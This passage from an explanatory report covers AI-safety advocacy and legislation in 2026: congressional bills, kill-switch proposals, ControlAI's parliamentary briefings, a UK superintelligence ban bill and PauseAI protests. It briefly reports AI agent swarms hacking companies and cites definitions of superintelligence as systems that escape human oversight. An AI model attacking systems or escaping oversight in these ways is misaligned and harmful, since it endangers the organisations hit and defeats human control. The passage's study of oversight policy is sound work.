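The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, published a supplement that supports the declaration's spirit and affirms its five headings but does not mention superintelligence. It adds eight demands of its own, including stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research. The supplement also stresses the technology's limitations compared with workers' knowledge and experience, whereas AI-risk groups fear that those limitations will soon disappear. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026),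 union leaders attacked "AI oligarchs" at a meeting with Sanders in April. They called for an equitable rollout that put workers in charge, which is a different goal from a halt.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise notes that the new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which invites the public to sign, opens with billionaires and moves on to surveillance, children and energy bills. It mentions extinction only in passing, in a hope that AI will not "wipe us out". Leicht predicted roughly this drift, although the text people are signing still includes the prohibition on superintelligence. Ekō asks only for a signature, and says the group behind the declaration will deliver the statement to policymakers and company executives.

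Different groups could probably agree on a more specific text if it covered less. Parents' groups, churches and unions could all support a law that makes companies pass independent tests before releasing an AI system. Child-safety groups would want tests for emotional manipulation, unions would want tests of systems that manage workers, and AI-risk groups would want tests for loss of control, including before a company uses a model internally. One agency could run all of them. Legislators might then keep the child-safety tests and drop the rest, so the AI-risk groups would need to decide before the campaign began whether they would still support the bill in that case.

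## How lawmakers took up a warning that named no bill

A bill that a coalition has agreed on may wait years before legislators take an interest in it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why that wait sometimes ends suddenly. His account can be used to defend Coxon, because the person who draws attention to a problem need not be the one who works out a solution.

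### Policy windows

Kingdon studied health and transport policy in Washington in the 1970s and described three largely separate processes. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work on solutions, which they may have favoured long before others noticed the problem. The political mood changes with elections, public opinion and pressure from organized interests. A *policy window* is a short period in which attention to a problem makes it possible to pass solutions prepared earlier. Someone still has to connect a solution to the problem while the politics allow it, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

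Suppose a river floods a town, and residents photograph the water in their kitchens. Six years earlier, an engineer drew up a drainage scheme, but the council would not pay for it. She proposes it again after the flood, and a newly elected council approves it within a month. The residents did not have to design a scheme themselves for their photographs to matter. But the photographs would probably have changed nothing if the engineer had no scheme, or if the council had just won an election by promising to cut spending.

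Coxon was in a similar position to the residents, except that the disaster he warned about had not happened yet. By Kingdon's account, Coxon's thread did not need to include a demand if other people had a proposal ready and politicians were willing to pass it.

### What existed before 8 September

Attention to the danger was already growing when Coxon posted. On 3 September, state legislators called the summer's incidents a warning shot in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Coxon's thread followed two days after the essay, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both.

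Lawmakers had already proposed solutions, too. Activists had spent years briefing Congress, and Sanders had announced his proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September. The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill was almost a year old (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Democrat and a Republican, had a bill to require a "kill switch", a way for people to shut an AI system down.

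The bill that news reports connected most closely with Coxon also predates his thread. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the thread with bringing three senators together on one bill. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a similar claim from people familiar with the negotiations.

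The senators' own statements point to an earlier start. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on *The View* that he was working on a bill about AI's "catastrophic risks" with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Thune said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, reports that Klobuchar told a hearing on 30 July that she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the August recess. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week, which would roughly match the schedule Klobuchar had set in July.

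Thune and Senator Klobuchar had already sponsored an AI bill together in the previous Congress. Klobuchar's office says it covered AI in critical infrastructure and in systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or health care. Aides said the new bill builds on that one, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This fits Kingdon's account well, because the two senators already had an approach to making AI developers accountable and adapted it when a more frightening problem arose.

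### From the thread to the election recess

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action in the three days after Coxon's post, but they proposed different measures. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Lieu promoted his kill switch and Sanders his ban, while Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong but supported a select committee because it would save other members' staff from studying AI.

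By the end of that week, details of the Senate bill had begun to leak. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test developers' products. If the government wanted to block a model's release, federal courts might have a role, and companies could challenge the decision there. The negotiators were also considering a provision to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

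Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, objected to that last provision because she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She raised concerns publicly on 9 September, the day after the thread. Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) still described the bill as the most likely vehicle for action that year.

The White House was a bigger obstacle. On the day Coxon posted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said the government already had enough power over the companies, which suggested he would not sign a new law. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies "can self-regulate" and that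 a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. Roll Call found that Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day.

Some critics on the left also doubted that Congress needed to pass anything. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested using existing laws and suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. Their view of existing law sounds like Trump's, but they wanted the government to use the powers it had, while he mostly wanted to show that it needed no more powers.

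On 11 September the House had four working days left before a recess that would last until after the November elections. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for his own kill-switch bill. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections.

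The companies would have controlled Kennedy's kill switch, whereas the Lieu–Moran bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A constituent who phoned to support "the kill switch" could therefore have meant either.

On 23 September Sanders and Casar released the text of their ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, notes that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act at about the same time. Five days later, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress still seemed able to pass before the elections was a weak one about the cost of electricity for data centres. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled. Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) quotes Cruz as saying that they still had no bipartisan agreement on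 the bill, so his committee could not take it up before the elections.

### What the laboratories asked for

The companies Coxon had accused of racing were also asking for rules. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", and said publicly that it wanted mandatory national requirements. By 14 September the heads of several large AI companies had called for a slower pace, and AI-related shares fell around the world.

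Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories could hold safety talks. The waiver was one of the "orphaned policies" on Green-Lowe's list. Of all the September proposals, it comes closest to the pacing agreements mentioned in Coxon's thread. In Kingdon's terms, an idea that had gone unused for at least a year gained a powerful advocate in Amodei within days of the thread.

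Anthropic went further in October and privately circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Faridi's (2026) summary of Politico's reporting, *Anthropic Proposes Congress Bill Mirroring Claude's Internal Safety Policies*, the draft closely follows a framework the company had promoted to officials since mid-2025. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

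The word "imminent" matters more than either number. A regulator could accept Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade and still be unable to show that any particular model was about to cause a disaster. The draft thus sets out what Congress should do, which Forlini thought Coxon had left open, but it might not stop the development he was worried about.

Anthropic may also have delayed the senators' bill. Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to a proposal when disagreements with the company put it on hold. A company can sincerely want regulation and still object to a particular version, but such disputes make its critics suspicious. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to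 weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

### The New York City hearing

Coxon's warning also reached a legislature with written proposals before it. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The other expected witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Three of those companies agreed to attend after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them.

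The council was considering a package of bills. One would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers in some circumstances, and another would require outside validation of some systems before their deployment in the city. Menin's own bill would give whistleblowers who reported violations by AI companies a share of the penalties the city recovered. Coxon's thread reported no violation, so it would not have qualified him for a payment.

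A city can do little about a race between national laboratories, and the package was still under consideration at the time of the hearing. But the council connected Coxon's warning to specific proposals and to the people who would vote on them, which the thread had not done.

### Where the federal measures stand

Congress has not passed any of the measures below, and any bill still pending will lapse on 3 January.

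| Measure | Before Coxon's thread | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Under negotiation since at least July | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | In the Senate since September 2025 | Sponsors asked for a vote in mid-September |
| Lieu–Moran kill switch | Already public | Too little support for a vote in mid-September |
| Kennedy kill switch | Not yet introduced | Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September |
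| Sanders–Casar Act | Summary only | Full text since 23 September; Casar was discussing a narrower bill by November |
| Anthropic's draft | Existed as a company framework | In private circulation in October |

Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, says they think the speed of AI development demands action. Much of what they have announced so far concerns how Congress is organized. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Moran and two Democrats are starting a House caucus on AI safety, though a caucus is an informal group and cannot send a bill to the floor.

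Even with majorities in both chambers, Democrats will need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules.

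### Did the missing demand matter?

Judging by these months, a warning may not need to make a demand if others have demands ready. Within a week of the thread, the sponsors of at least three older bills were using the alarm to promote them. The thread's vagueness probably helped, because people who disagreed about the remedy could all respond to it. Cruz and Moran would have found it harder to welcome a warning that endorsed Sanders's ban.

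But the demands were less ready to become law than this reading assumes. The most likely bill had no public text, and Sanders's bill had none for another two weeks. The House had only four working days left, too few for any sponsor to finish a draft, settle the dispute over state laws and win a vote. In Kingdon's terms, politics was one reason for the failure, and the lack of a prepared solution was another.

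A more critical reading is that Coxon named no remedies, which let each politician attach a favourite one, so attention passed without a law. Politicians did propose a variety of remedies, and continued to after September. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers.

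It is much less clear that Coxon caused the variety or could have prevented it. The competing bills and the split among Democrats predated his thread, and Trump and Johnson opposed new rules regardless of which bill came first. If he had named a bill, the best candidate might have been Hawley and Blumenthal's, since it already had a text and sponsors from both parties. Naming it could have brought a measurable increase in cosponsors, but the bill would almost certainly not have become law before the elections.

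The lack of a specific demand therefore explains little of the failure in September. It could matter more in 2027, when lawmakers will have more time to pass a bill and several sponsors will be competing for support. By then, however, Coxon's role may be over, and the most influential speaker may be a campaigner with a bill to promote.

### Telling the thread's effect from the summer's hacks

It is hard to credit Coxon even with the attention, because so much else happened at the same time. The best evidence that his thread had an effect of its own is Reuters' finding that it drew a broader reaction from lawmakers than earlier warnings from laboratory staff had, including from some who did not often speak about AI. But those earlier warnings came before AI agents had hacked real companies, and the thread might have had less effect if he had posted it in the spring.

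Some lawmakers based their arguments on the hacks. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger to computer systems. Hawley separately sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face. He could have done both without Coxon's resignation, though they might have drawn less attention.

Researchers could estimate the thread's effect by compiling a dated record of every statement about AI by a member of Congress from June to October, noting whether each one cited the hacks, Coxon, a company's appeal or a constituent. If the number of statements rose sharply in late July and was still rising in early September, the thread may have added little. If it jumped on 9 September and most of the new statements cited Coxon, the thread probably added a lot. The useful period is short because from 13 September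 members were also reacting to Amodei.

Drafts of the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill would be just as informative. If the July version already contained the duty of care and the government auditors, the thread was not the reason for including them. If the negotiators added them in the week after 8 September, the thread may have strengthened the bill as well as publicizing it.

Researchers could measure the effect of earlier campaigning by comparing offices that activists had briefed with offices they had not. In a hypothetical example, the share of briefed offices calling for new rules rises from 10% before the thread to 40% a week later, while the share of other offices rises from 5% to 15%. The 10-point rise among the other offices is roughly the effect of the week's events without a briefing, and the extra 20 points among briefed offices suggest that briefings made members more ready to respond.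 But activists may have briefed the members most likely to agree with them, so researchers would have to compare offices with similar records on AI.

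## Letters, calls and briefings to lawmakers

In two American state legislatures, researchers studying subjects other than AI chose at random which members would hear from constituents about a bill. In both, hearing from constituents made members more likely to support the bill. Nobody has yet compared briefed and unbriefed offices on AI in this way. The fullest record of AI briefings comes from Britain, where the campaign group ControlAI has been briefing members of Parliament since late 2024.

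### What an office does with a message

A junior staff member or intern is usually the first to read a message sent to a congressional office. They check that the sender lives in the lawmaker's district or state, then sort the message by what it asks for. The lawmaker may read a few of the most moving letters in full, but mostly sees the rest as totals, such as 40 letters for a bill and 12 against.

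Letters that cite a bill number are easy for congressional staff to sort. If a voter writes only that she is terrified of superintelligence, an intern could file her letter under technology or national security, and can reply with little more than a paragraph about the senator's interest in both. If she asks the senator to sponsor S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill, the intern can count her letter among the requests for that bill, and she can later check whether the senator sponsored it. Campaigners will need a new bill number for their scripts when S. 2938 lapses in January.

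As many as 90% of the messages that legislators receive may be templates to which the sender adds only a name. Staff prefer messages that constituents write themselves, because they see the effort as a sign of how much the writer cares. In one survey of congressional staff, 70% said that fewer than 50 personalized messages could be enough for their office to consider a requested action if the member was undecided. That is encouraging for a small campaign, but an office can consider an action without taking it, and staff whose job is to answer letters may overestimate what letters achieve. Some offices also lose messages, or count them without discussing the totals.

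### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Voting records are better evidence than staff opinions. The political scientist Daniel Bergan published the first experiment of this kind in 2009. He worked with a New Hampshire campaign for smoke-free workplaces, whose supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators. Those legislators were about 20 percentage points more likely than the others to support the campaign's position on the key votes.

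In 2015 Bergan and Richard Cole published a similar experiment, which used phone calls to Michigan legislators about a school anti-bullying bill. Calls from constituents raised a legislator's probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. If calls had the same effect on every member of a 100-seat chamber where 45 already supported a bill, the expected total would rise to 57, enough to pass it.

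AI campaigners should expect less from Congress than from state legislatures. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members, each representing about 3,500 people, whereas a member of the US House represents more than 700,000. A dozen emails about one bill would stand out to a New Hampshire representative but probably go unnoticed in a congressional office. The state bills were also ordinary domestic measures, which legislators could support without having a view about a race with China.

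Contacting legislators may work partly by telling them what they don't know about their voters' opinions. In a 1963 study, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared opinion in congressional districts with what the members believed it was. The correlation was 0.63 on civil rights, which was widely debated, but only 0.19 on foreign affairs. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson later sent some New Mexico legislators poll results from their districts, and those legislators voted more in line with local opinion than colleagues who had not received the results. Superintelligence is a new subject for most lawmakers, so they may know as little about their voters' views on it as the members in the 1963 study knew about their voters' views on foreign affairs.

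### How ControlAI approaches a lawmaker

ControlAI began its British campaign in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, according to Leticia García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The group wrote to as many parliamentarians as it could to ask for a meeting. At each meeting, usually two of its staff explained why experts fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction, then asked the parliamentarian to support a public statement.

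By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. About 42% were for members of the House of Commons and 35% for members of the House of Lords. The rest were for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to go first. The number then grew steadily with each briefing until it reached 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and each new signature took less work. Early on, several staff members and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but lawmakers did sign. This qualifies the results of the message trials, in which extinction came last. Those trials tested a few sentences on the public, while ControlAI had a whole meeting with each lawmaker and could answer questions.

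One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. Forlini made the same complaint about Coxon's thread. García Martínez now raises possible next steps earlier in the conversation. Backbenchers can put a question to a minister, speak in a debate or sign an amendment, even though they cannot stop superintelligence. ControlAI goes back to its supporters with requests like these.

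ControlAI credits its progress to this method. It started with short campaigns, including one on deepfakes and one around the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It then began a sustained campaign about superintelligence, first using traditional lobbying methods, but found their results hard to judge. It noticed a clear improvement after it switched to direct briefings and requests. The change of method is not the only possible explanation. García Martínez also mentions the spread of deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development, and both would have made lawmakers easier to interest in 2025 whatever the group did.

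### What the supporters signed

The British statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

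ControlAI's *How to Help* quotes the promise from the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto. A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the government to do what the party told voters it would do. The statement does not specify a bill, date or threshold, or mention a ban. Supporters agree to have their name and photograph on ControlAI's website, but do not commit to voting for anything.

Supporters can also want quite different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who has led the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*) that success would mean guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat. She also wanted "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities, which some people who fear an AI race would not welcome.

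By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Ahmed reported more than 125 supporters at the end of July.

The group has since taken the method abroad. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in total, plus more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress over a similar period, and most of the other meetings were with congressional staff. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany, and Miotti reported that the group had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Germany and Canada combined.

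ControlAI also asks the public to write to lawmakers. Miotti reports that more than 30,000 people used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. In Britain, subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which the group believes led directly to five to ten signatures, or at best about one for every 1,000 emails. As a rough comparison, about 48.5% of the British parliamentarians it briefed who did not already support the campaign signed.

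The comparison is biased against the emails, since some of them may have persuaded an MP to accept a meeting, and MPs who accept one are already more interested than average. But the emails take ControlAI very little effort, while a briefing takes two people and about an hour of a politician's time. A reader who wants to help could reasonably use the email to ask their MP directly to accept a briefing.

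### Was it fast?

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. Its authors, lgonza and a colleague, belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

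They compared the campaigns on how many people each signed up, how long that took, how many staff worked on Parliament, how much each asked of its supporters and how new the issue was. They concluded that ControlAI was "at or near the top" for speed of recruitment and had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

The result depends heavily on who is counted. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while several other campaigns counted only MPs. The table gives the post's figures for MPs only. It leaves out three campaigns that counted local councillors, voters or members of parliamentary groups.

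| Campaign | MPs | Time taken | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | 0.5–2 |
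| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 3–5 |

ControlAI is in the middle by this measure. Its pace may have been slower than the table suggests, because lgonza and the co-author count from December 2024, while García Martínez says the group began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024.

Still, the other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. A poll showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. ControlAI had to explain what superintelligence was before it could ask for anything. Getting about 7% of MPs to sign under those conditions is respectable, though not a record.

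The post rates ControlAI's request as a high level of commitment and the Big Ask's as moderate to high. The rating for ControlAI seems generous, because its statement repeats a manifesto promise. One critic checked what five randomly chosen MPs on the list had said about AI and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. The others had talked about subjects like deepfakes and data centres, or had apparently said nothing. Five is a small sample, but anyone could check the whole list. Counting speeches and parliamentary questions before and after each MP signed would test the campaign better than counting names.

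ControlAI has also concentrated on backbenchers, while AI companies talk to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and their co-author found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Many of those meetings were presumably about investment and public services, not superintelligence. But the British government controls most of Parliament's time, so a campaign can win over many backbenchers and still not get a vote.

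### Two debates and an amendment

The signatures did lead to other activity in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

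Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer whom ControlAI had also supported, asked about plans for an international moratorium. In that debate, recorded in Hansard (2026), several peers accepted the warning but rejected the demand. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable, and Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop the technology first. The Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster were among those who supported a prohibition or moratorium.

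Lord Tarassenko, who was sceptical of a more ambitious demand, responded with a smaller one. Companies currently let the government's AI Security Institute test their models voluntarily, and he wanted ministers to consult on making this testing compulsory. His response is an argument for making an ambitious demand even when it will fail. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, committed to neither demand. She said the government was prepared to take further action but that she could not speculate about legislation. Debates of this type end without a vote.

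In March the campaign moved to the Commons, where Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

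An amendment is more practical than a new bill because the government has already made time for the bill being amended. But this amendment could be used to switch off only computers in Britain, and Berger told Ahmed that the country relied completely on American and Chinese models. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September Sobel, an MP, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had written it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill set out its demand in nearly full detail, whereas the warning Coxon published the same day made no demand.

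ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's published draft, takes a different approach to the definition from the Sanders–Casar Act. It does not compare AI with people across a list of tasks. Superintelligence is instead a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This would exclude a model that is merely better than people at most office work. But nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so in practice the draft depends on controlling three kinds of precursor:

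- **Resources.** Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and for what, and report any suspected offence.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against making models materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technologies without meaningful human control.
- **Automated AI research.** Nobody could intentionally pursue it unless a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage.

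The rule on skills could cover ordinary products. An AI agent that can run an online shop and spend the profits on more servers would seem to have the skill of acquiring money. Under the draft, ministers must keep the precautions proportionate to the risk, but they decide what counts as proportionate.

Under the proposed law, someone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could pay up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever was greater. Inspectors could enter premises and test systems, and the Home Secretary could suspend work that risked contributing to superintelligence. The law would take effect three months after it passed and would have no end date. The text still contains errors. For example, the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

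The ban would cover only work done substantially in Britain. It would probably apply to much of what Google DeepMind does in London, but not to a model that OpenAI trains in Texas. The draft therefore also requires the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year.

The bill will almost certainly fail. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, one proposed by an individual member rather than the government. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that such bills very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time. The government had already told Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that a ban was not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

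Members often introduce such bills to draw attention to an issue, and Sobel argued beforehand in PoliticsHome that his would make the government "reckon with the threats on our doorstep". The bill also asked more of supporters than the original statement had. Within a week, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). By May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the much milder statement. If most of the 70 were among them, ControlAI's plan of starting with an easy request and returning with a harder one worked fairly well, but confirming this would require comparing the two lists of names.

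### International principles first

Sobel and ControlAI want a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, but Burnham has since chosen to seek international agreement first. On 30 November he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

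The result is mixed for ControlAI. Sobel had asked for AI safety to be part of the G20 presidency, and it will be, though there is no evidence that Burnham chose it because of the campaign. But the 125 lawmakers who signed the statement asked for binding regulation in Britain, and that now has to wait for other governments to reach an agreement.

The change also affects what a constituent should ask for. A letter urging an MP to support Sobel's bill requests something the government has refused. A letter would probably be more useful in the next few months if it asked the MP to find out what the "independent checks" would be, who would carry them out and whether a company could release a model that failed them, because ministers have not yet decided these points.

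## Protests, walkouts and the demands they carry

A placard holds only a few words, too few for the kind of question a letter to an MP can include, such as who will test AI models. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Elmore and Miles discuss someone whose sign said only "Careful Now" because little else that they fully endorsed would fit. Elmore and Miles settle on "Pause AI" as a suitable phrase. Most AI protests since 2023 have used some version of it, though organizers have disagreed about who should pause and on what conditions.

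### From two protesters to several hundred

PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma set up a Discord server and recruited its first members there. A handful of people came to its first protest that May. By October its supporters were planning protests in seven places across six countries, according to the announcement *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. Joseph Miller, the director of the British group, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and the organizer attended that group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office.

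In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that the group now has branches in more than 15 countries and has spent less than $600,000 in three years. Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and the post is an appeal for funds, so its account of the group's achievements is not neutral, though it is candid about the demand. PauseAI wants a pause anchored in a binding international treaty, but would back a better way of preventing catastrophe. It publicly calls for a pause because a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". It mostly leaves the drafting to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI.

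In 2025 a few activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike over superintelligence to put more direct pressure on AI companies. Climate hunger strikers had usually addressed governments instead. Guido Reichstadter's strike outside Anthropic lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, told Transformer that a one-day protest does not pressure a company, but that "coming every day" and "actually being annoying" might.

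On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI (2026) announced that the marchers wanted chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Pull the Plug wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Some marchers had other concerns. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes picture-book illustrators angry about copyright, people worried about data centres' water use, and a musician who wanted a licensing scheme.

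Estimates of the crowd's size vary widely. Transformer put it at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled marching with "thousands". PauseAI's figure of just over 300 is close to Transformer's and is probably about right.

### Asking companies to pause if the others do

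Trazzi went on to organize Stop the AI Race, which makes a more precise demand. Stop The AI Race (2026) asked Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to publicly commit to stop developing frontier models if every other lab credibly did the same, with independent auditors checking. On 21 March its supporters marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI.

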